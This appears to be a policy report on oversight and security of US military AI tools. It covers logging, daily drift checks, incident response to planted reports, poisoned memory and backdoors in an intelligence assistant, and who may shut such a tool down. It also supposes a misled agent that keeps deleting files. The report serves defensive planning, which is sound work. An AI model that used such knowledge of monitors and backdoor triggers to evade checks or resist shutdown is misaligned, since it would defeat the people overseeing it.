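Some Pentagon AI projects may not yet have plans for monitoring after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an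 early stage, but designing logs into a tool is cheaper than adding them later. The Pentagon division that helps staff learn the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts by February.

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct, months later, how the tool produced an answer. It should record the user's request, the documents the tool read, the actions it took, its answer, and the versions of the model and its standing instructions. Saving only the question and answer would show that the submarine was missing from the summary but not which report caused the omission. The log needs the same protection as the reports and should be kept on a separate system where even the tool's ordinary administrators can't change old entries.

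Staff can detect some changes in a tool's behaviour by asking it the same hundred questions every morning. With its randomness switched off, an unchanged model should give nearly the same answers each time, so a sudden difference suggests that someone has altered the weights or settings. This check won't catch a planted document that isn't among the test reports, or a backdoor triggered only by one class of submarine. Analysts therefore also need to count the ships in a random sample of pictures themselves, and compare some summaries with the original reports.

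Security teams should also look for unusual activity, such as an account that opens far more files than usual or contacts a new address. An agent's legitimate work can look like theft, so the Department of Defense guide requires a written agreement on what the tool will do when it connects to another system. The guide also warns that opponents may flood a tool with junk data or send queries designed to make monitoring expensive. An opponent can keep the security team busy by asking strange questions if each one triggers a long investigation. The guide allows an official to accept the risk of no monitoring, with a written justification, but this should be very rare for a tool that reads foreign documents.

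#### Who may stop it

NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Someone with the authority to take that action must be available at all hours. If only a senior official can stop the tool, a misled AI agent may keep deleting files until that official can be reached. But giving everyone that authority could let an opponent disable the tool during a battle by provoking a false alarm.

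A sensible compromise is to restrict the tool in stages. The officer on watch can immediately withdraw its permission to send, change or delete anything, and mark its new answers as unverified. The commander who depends on the tool then decides whether to switch it off completely. A different person should approve the restart after seeing the evidence, because the people who need the tool will be keen to have it back.

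### Responding to an incident

NSPM-11 defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage". Spillage is the movement of classified information onto a system that isn't approved to hold it. The definition covers malfunctions as well as attacks, which is helpful because staff often can't tell them apart at first and shouldn't wait for proof of an attack before responding. But the published text never uses the term in an order, though a classified annex may. Section 1512 of the 2026 defence act requires a Pentagon policy that includes incident reporting for AI, and the House Armed Services Committee has proposed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme in its text for the next act.

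Suppose the analyst finds a submarine mentioned in the original reports that the assistant's summary left out. The watch officer cuts the assistant's outgoing connections and its power to change records, but leaves the machine running because shutting it down could erase evidence from its working memory, such as passwords, recent conversations or an intruder's program.

Investigators then copy that memory, the logs, the weights, the settings and the document store to a separate system. They record a hash of each copy and a list of everyone who handles it, so they can later show that nobody altered the evidence. They have to do this before anyone restores the tool, because the repair may overwrite what they need. Staff also have to suspend the usual disposal rules, since the Pentagon's guide calls for securely destroying a retired model's weights and test results.

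Next, staff cancel every credential the assistant held or could have read, including tokens that another computer might still accept. They issue replacements from a machine the intruder never touched, because the intruder could otherwise collect the new ones. Cancelling the credentials alerts the intruder, so a counter-intelligence officer might prefer to watch him for a few days first. During that time, nobody should base decisions on the assistant's answers. If the tool ran on a contractor's system, the contractor may also have to report the incident within 72 hours.

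To find the cause, investigators rerun the original question on an isolated copy and change one part at a time.

| What they change | Likely cause if the submarine reappears |
|---|---|
| Remove one report | Planted instructions or false information in that report |
| Load the archived version of the model | Altered weights or a faulty update |
| Load the archived settings and standing instructions | A change by an administrator or intruder |
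| Clear the saved notes from earlier conversations | A false note in the tool's memory |

They have to run each version several times, because the submarine might reappear by chance. The fault may also require two causes together, such as a backdoor and a report that contains its trigger. Removing either one would then make the fault disappear.

Once staff know the cause, they can restore the last version from before it took effect. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, make this fairly quick. Restoring the model alone won't help if the planted report is still in the store or the false note in the memory. Restoring an earlier version also won't help if the vendor's original file contained the backdoor, because every archived copy will contain it too. The testers should repeat the attack on the restored tool before the analyst uses it again, and someone should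 tell her what went wrong. War on the Rocks argues that people bypass systems they don't trust, and they are more likely to trust one again if somebody explains the fault.

### Finding the decisions it influenced

Restoring a model is easier than tracing the assistant's summaries, because the model is a file with a known hash and the agency can compare it with an archived copy. The assistant sent a summary to other commands every day. An officer may have copied a sentence from one into a briefing that a second officer then used to plan a patrol, and the plan would not mention the assistant. NSPM-11's definition covers the recovery of AI systems, but not what people did on the systems' advice.

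Omissions are especially hard to trace. If the assistant had invented a submarine called *Orel*, staff could search later documents for the name, but they can't search for a submarine that nobody mentioned.

How much staff have to review depends on when the fault began. If the last reliable check was a week ago, they have seven daily summaries to review, but if nobody has checked since the tool arrived three months ago, they have about 90. They can run the stored questions and documents through the restored tool and start with the answers that differ from the old ones, although the restored tool may repeat some of the old mistakes. Decisions that can still be reversed should come first.

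In wartime, the review could become very large. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. There is no public evidence that anyone had compromised the tool. If someone had, and an analyst needed 15 minutes to recheck each target, the full list would take 250 hours. Ten analysts would need just over three working days, and by then pilots would have struck many of the targets.

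The agency can make a later search easier by giving every answer a number and requiring staff to keep it when they reuse the text. Staff will sometimes leave out the number, especially when they retype a sentence or repeat it aloud in a meeting. The tool should also record who received each answer so that the agency can send every recipient a correction.

### Working without the tool

The unit still has to do its job while investigators look for the cause. A second model helps if the first one is faulty, but it may make the same mistake if it is given the same planted report. The unit therefore also needs a way to work from the original material without AI.

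Staffing is the biggest difficulty. A team that runs the Fort Campbell cyber workflow four times a week needs 60 hours of work a week with the Army's agent, or one and a half full-time staff, and 400 hours without it, or ten full-time staff. The Army can't quickly bring back people it has moved to other jobs, and the skills of those who stay will fade too. An agency that adopts an AI tool to reduce staffing should therefore decide how many trained people to keep for an outage and count their pay as part of the tool's cost.

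Those people can't do everything the tool did, so the commander has to choose in advance which work will wait. The naval analysts might count submarines every day but other ships only twice a week. They need direct access to the satellite pictures and intercepts, a simple viewer that doesn't depend on the assistant, a recent copy of their reference data and another way to send a report. Since Maven has replaced several older systems, some units may no longer have the software they once fell back on.

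The unit should practise working without the assistant under realistic conditions. An officer can switch it off for a day without warning and measure how long the analysts take to produce the minimum report and how many ships they miss. The most likely problems are ordinary ones, such as an expired password for the picture archive or a checklist that only the assistant can open.

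## Government rules and the dispute over speed

An agency can skip practice outages or keep poor logs for years unless a rule forbids it and somebody checks. American agencies get their rules from presidential memorandums, acts of Congress and their own officials. Many of the rules for AI are less than a year old. Officials and critics disagree about whether those rules delay useful tools or come too late to make them safe.

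### Who writes the rules

Under US law, a national security system is one used for intelligence work, for commanding forces, in a weapon or directly for a military mission, or one that holds classified information. Routine systems such as payroll don't count. The naval analyst's assistant clearly qualifies because it runs on the secret network. GenAI.mil is harder to place because staff use it for both office paperwork and military exercise orders. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which President Trump signed on 12 June, extends the term to Pentagon and intelligence systems holding information whose theft or alteration would cripple the mission. Officials therefore have to judge the portal by the most sensitive material in it.

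The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for civilian agencies' ordinary systems, NIST writes technical standards for them, and CISA can order the agencies to fix a flaw. OMB's main memo on AI, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" uses before launch, assess their effects and keep monitoring them. The memo doesn't cover national security systems.

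The Committee on National Security Systems sets the rules for national security systems, and agencies must follow its directives. Its four members are the NSA and the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government. NIST's standards apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise, so the technical requirements for national security systems can be nearly the same as those for other federal systems. But the committee can change the requirements for national security systems, and three of its four members represent organisations that use those systems.

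The NSA's director can order emergency action when he learns of a serious threat, and his orders also cover systems that contractors run for an agency. A 2022 memorandum also allowed the NSA to issue standing directives, but NSPM-12 moves any directives worth keeping to the committee. The NSA can therefore act quickly against an attack, but it can't require separate identities for AI agents without the committee.

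The same memorandum contains two limits that could matter for AI tools. The NSA can't examine an agency's systems for weaknesses without first informing that agency's chief information officer. And no measure under the memorandum may "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities. If that sentence is read literally, a command could use it to resist an order to disconnect a compromised targeting tool during a war.

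New rules on reporting incidents are also due. The NSA had until 11 August to recommend which incidents agencies must report, the committee then had 60 days to adopt the recommendations, and agencies had another 60 to update their policies. If everyone used the full time, the last step would end on 9 December 2026. Agencies must also count their national security systems every year, but they are required to give only the total, which won't show how many systems contain an AI model.

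### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

NSPM-11, the 5 June memorandum that also limits vendors' control over military AI, sets national policy under four headings. *Adoption* directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". *Adaptation* favours commercial and open-source products from many suppliers, and custom-built ones where those are inadequate. *Assurance* requires tools to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. *Accountability* holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and bans unlawful surveillance and censorship.

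These aims can conflict, and the memorandum neither ranks them nor sets pass marks. A robust system, for example, must keep "a level of performance" outside its intended conditions, so an image model that finds 60 per cent of vehicles in a dust storm might pass or fail depending on who writes the test.

The White House left such details to later documents. Ninety days from 5 June was 3 September, and 120 days was 3 October.

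| Due in 2026 | Document or task | Who had to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
| 3 September | Plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range | The president's science adviser and OMB |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Not stated |
| 3 October | Security strategy with baseline practices for all agencies | The Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the NSA |
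| 3 October | Standard test methods | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
| 3 October | Faster purchase of new models from several vendors | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Exchanges for sharing data and models across networks | The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence |

By early December there was no clear public sign that officials had issued the governance policy, the security strategy or the test methods. This is only weak evidence that they missed the deadlines, because White House officials review the strategy and test methods before publication, with no time limit, and some of the methods may stay secret. The governance policy's apparent absence is more worrying, because the committee and OMB had to issue it, not just submit a draft, and agencies are supposed to update their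 own rules afterwards.

The timetable also required purchasing staff to redesign how they buy models by the same day that the baseline security practices were due, so they may have finished without seeing those practices. Agencies must review their rules every year and can correct a mismatch then, but contracts signed in the meantime may lack the right terms. The model exchanges could let testers examine each model once for everybody, but a backdoor they missed would spread to every agency that took the model.

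NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The older memorandum gave more specific guidance. According to Toh's *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), it required cost-benefit assessments, independent reviewers and protected routes for whistleblowers, but also gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive its safeguards. Agencies that took that guidance seriously have lost useful instructions, unless the new governance policy restores them.

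### Section 1512 and the Pentagon's own rules

Congress had already told the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the policy to cover seven threats: malicious code in model files, altered models, data leaks, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, model extraction (copying a model or what it has learned) and jailbreaks (in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

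The list doesn't mention poisoned training data, patterns that deceive image models, or agents with too much access. It follows the word "including", so the Pentagon can add them, and an official could treat poisoned data as a supply-chain attack. Agents with too much access are the most serious omission, because the Pentagon can reduce that danger itself without waiting for better models. The policy must also cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training throughout a tool's life.

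The act became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to produce the first of two documents. The second, a report to the armed services committees, was due on 31 August. It had to identify security gaps and assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including foreign models. There is no clear public sign of either document. The committees may have received the report privately, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it.

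Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued a related instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes its rules for programmers who use AI. Programmers must treat code from a model as unverified and test it as carefully as code a person wrote. A person must approve AI-made changes to anything critical to security or safety. Non-public Pentagon code and documents may go only into AI services that the department has approved and that run on its own systems. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

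The instruction covers only software development, so it doesn't meet the whole of section 1512. But it requires Pentagon organisations that write their own software to use only AI services built to the security requirements in the department's 2025 tailoring guide, which was otherwise mostly optional. A personal Claude Code account like the one in the Accenture allegations would plainly break the new rules. The instruction can't stop a programmer from opening one, though, so the network still has to block such accounts.

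Some of the Pentagon's older AI principles have less force. Alissa Czyz, who led the Government Accountability Office's October review, told KJZZ that the department's six responsible AI tenets, which include real-time monitoring, come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Four of the ten project officials her team surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets.

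### What Executive Order 14409 and the next defence act add

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the most advanced AI models and cyber security. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as a voluntary regime for developers, with a proposed clearinghouse for AI cyber security. A vendor that takes part may learn about attacks sooner and pass on better protection to its military customers. If the scheme is voluntary, as the firm says, an agency can't use it to compel a vendor to do so and has to put the duty in the vendor's contract.

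Congress is also considering new rules in the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also create a framework for getting new models onto the Pentagon's shared platforms quickly, covering their security and authorization as well as their installation. (This framework is section 1512 of the new bill and has nothing to do with section 1512 of the current act.)

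*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the bill. The proposals include standard documents for the Pentagon's risk-management process, grants to help small firms get cyber security certification, and a contract rule against using government data to train commercial models. The contract rule would be the most useful for AI tools, because an agency can't retrieve a secret once a vendor has trained a model on it.

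None of this was law in mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act. Democrats will take control of both chambers in the new year, so the text may change.

### Allied rules

The UK Ministry of Defence put its requirements for AI into one document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow. It covers safety, security and ethics throughout a system's life, and requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This makes it clearer who should have acted when a tool goes wrong. The Pentagon's memo on responsible AI is less clear on this point. However, the officer works for the organisation that wants to use the tool, and may come under pressure to approve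 it.

NATO has much less power over its members. Its six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but each country applies them under its own law. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a testing network across the alliance. NATO can set binding requirements for its own headquarters and networks. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its operations command about six months after setting out what it needed, which is very quick for a military purchase. Outsiders can't judge how well the system was tested, because NATO doesn't appear to have published any results.

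Australia's general policy on AI in government exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence agencies. The country's signals intelligence agency publishes a separate *Information Security Manual*, in which it has told developers of language-model applications since 2024 to address ten common risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit group for software security. Prompt injection is first on the list. This gives developers something more concrete to test than NSPM-11 does, although an Australian official, like an American one, can accept the remaining risk and let the system run.

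### The case for moving faster

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the case for speed in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for an "AI-first" force. The strategy treats restrictions on data sharing and slow authorizations and testing as obstacles. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and it argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using models that do not behave exactly as their users want. Under the strategy, staff should have new frontier models within 30 days of public release. In NSPM-11, Trump likewise complained of "undue bureaucracy" and ordered agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff.

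Whether an older model puts a force at a disadvantage depends on the job. A team defending a network against attackers who rent the newest models may need them too. The ship-counting model would probably gain more from better pictures of ships than from a newer design. A new model can also be safer than the one an agency already has, but not always. On Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, Claude Opus 5 resisted attackers better than the older Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol, also a recent model, did much worse than either.

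Supporters of speed also argue that slow approval drives staff to unapproved tools. This is plausible, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that almost half of employees had used AI against company policy. Yet CISA's acting head uploaded contracting files to the public version of ChatGPT even though CISA's parent department had its own assistant. GenAI.mil's rapid growth shows that staff want AI, but not how many switched to it from unapproved tools. The Pentagon's section 1512 report should contain better evidence, because it had to include an assessment of unauthorised software. Publishing the number of staff who used unapproved tools before and after GenAI.mil opened would help settle the question without revealing secrets.

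The claim that Biden's memorandum caused much of the delay is weaker. In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House says the memorandum burdened adoption but names no tool that it held up. The White House also praises the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks, which officials announced in May, a month before Trump rescinded the old memorandum. GenAI.mil had opened five months before that announcement. The old rules may have slowed other projects, but they evidently didn't prevent the administration's biggest ones.

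### The case that checks have fallen behind

Not all the critics want the Pentagon to slow down. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Vinh Nguyen rejects the choice between rushing AI into use and halting it. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks NSPM-11 requires both speed and safeguards, but he warns that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". By that reasoning, much of the memorandum's promise depends on the missing test methods.

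Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the two presidents' policies. He doubts that this administration will do what it says, and wants Congress to keep watching. His argument is about trust in officials, so a better technical standard wouldn't answer it. Toh is mainly concerned about the intelligence agencies. The 2026 defence act requires them to track qualities such as the "efficacy" and "safety" of their AI, and he worries that this will become a box-ticking exercise unless somebody turns those words into measurable requirements.

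The Government Accountability Office provides the best evidence that oversight has fallen behind. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that time officials in four parts of the department had problems it could have helped with. The council still has no charter setting how often it meets. The plan's tasks cover much more than security, so an incomplete one doesn't necessarily leave a tool open to attack. Six of the ten surveyed officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations, which is partly a good sign because it shows that those projects had been checked for risks.

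The dates also support the critics. Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, two months before the section 1512 policy was due and six months before the deadline for baseline security practices. The assessments of major AI systems under section 1533 aren't due until 2028. Staff therefore received the tools before the department had common rules for them. However, older security rules applied, and government specialists helped test the portal's models. Because most test results are secret, the critics can show that common standards came late, but not how much testing agencies did without them.

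The Accenture allegations fit the critics' complaint about poor discipline, but they are a weak argument for delaying approved tools. If WIRED's sources are right, the contractor used an unapproved account. Longer testing of GenAI.mil wouldn't have prevented that, though network blocks and limited logins might have.

### Whether faster approval means weaker checks

Approval consists of testing and waiting, and officials can cut the waiting without making the tool less safe. Suppose approval takes 180 days, with 20 spent on testing and 160 spent in queues or on copying the same facts into different forms. An agency could meet the 30-day target by cutting 150 days of waiting while keeping all 20 days of testing. Standard risk-management documents, as in the proposed defence act, would help reduce the waiting.

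If proper testing takes 60 days, the agency can meet the same target only by skipping tests or running more of them at once. If testers have time for only 150 tests instead of 300, and the tool passes them all, the failure rate they can't rule out doubles from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Extra staff can run more tests in parallel, but they can't shorten a month-long trial of whether soldiers stop checking the tool's answers.

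Meeting the 30-day target therefore also depends on hiring enough testers. If four vendors each release five models a year and each model takes one team 20 working days to test, the agency needs 400 team-days a year. One team working 200 days a year can do half of that, so the agency would have to turn down half the models or give each one ten days. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts in the responsible AI division, which helps staff follow the guidelines but isn't the department's main group of testers. If the testing teams are equally short of people, the target will almost certainly weaken the checks.

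Officials can also vary the speed according to what a tool can do. An agency could let staff draft unclassified letters with a new model within days, because a bad draft is easy to discard. It should wait until testers have carried out a full attack on the installed tool before letting the same model read foreign intercepts and send reports, since nobody can recall a leaked secret. Meanwhile, the old model can keep doing the sensitive work. The danger is that staff gradually start using an approved drafting tool for operational jobs. To prevent this, the agency has to limit the tool's accounts and data connections, because people in a hurry will ignore a "drafting only" label.

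The waiver board's effect on security depends on which requirements it waives. If it waives duplicate forms, approval gets faster with little loss of security, but if it waives attack tests, the critics are right to worry about security. The Pentagon could publish how many forms and tests it has waived without naming any tool.

### Who can enforce the rules

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
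|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | The president, and agency heads, who can end a vendor's contract | Outsiders can't sue under it |
| Committee directives under NSPM-12 | The committee's members, and the NSA in an emergency | Measures may not impede military or intelligence activities |
| Section 1512 | Congress, through hearings and budgets | It contains no penalty for a missed deadline |
| The September software instruction | The Pentagon's chief information officer and the officials who authorise systems | They first have to notice the unapproved tool |
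| The six responsible AI tenets | Senior Pentagon officials, if they choose to | They are only a memo |
| Security clauses in contracts | Contracting officers and, for false claims, the courts | They bind only companies whose contracts contain them |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody can compel a developer to join | Participation is voluntary |

Congress can withhold money to pressure officials who miss a deadline. Field notes that the Senate's version of the new defence act would limit travel funds until the defence secretary reports on progress in software purchasing. Legislators could do the same for the section 1512 policy. The Legal 500 expects intense oversight of Pentagon contracts from the incoming Democratic majorities.

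Congressional committees may have trouble getting information from contractors. On 20 November, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House at once when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring explain that contractors must also withhold any communications that officials decide are privileged. If a committee asked a company about an incident involving an AI agent on a Pentagon network, the committee might never receive some of the emails that would explain it.

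The official who grants a tool's authorization to operate has the most direct power over it before it is in use, because a refusal keeps it off the network. Gabriele Chiulli's memo on the Army's battlefield prototype led to changes within weeks, according to the Army. His successors will find it harder to insist on such changes if a board can waive the tests that would reveal the faults.
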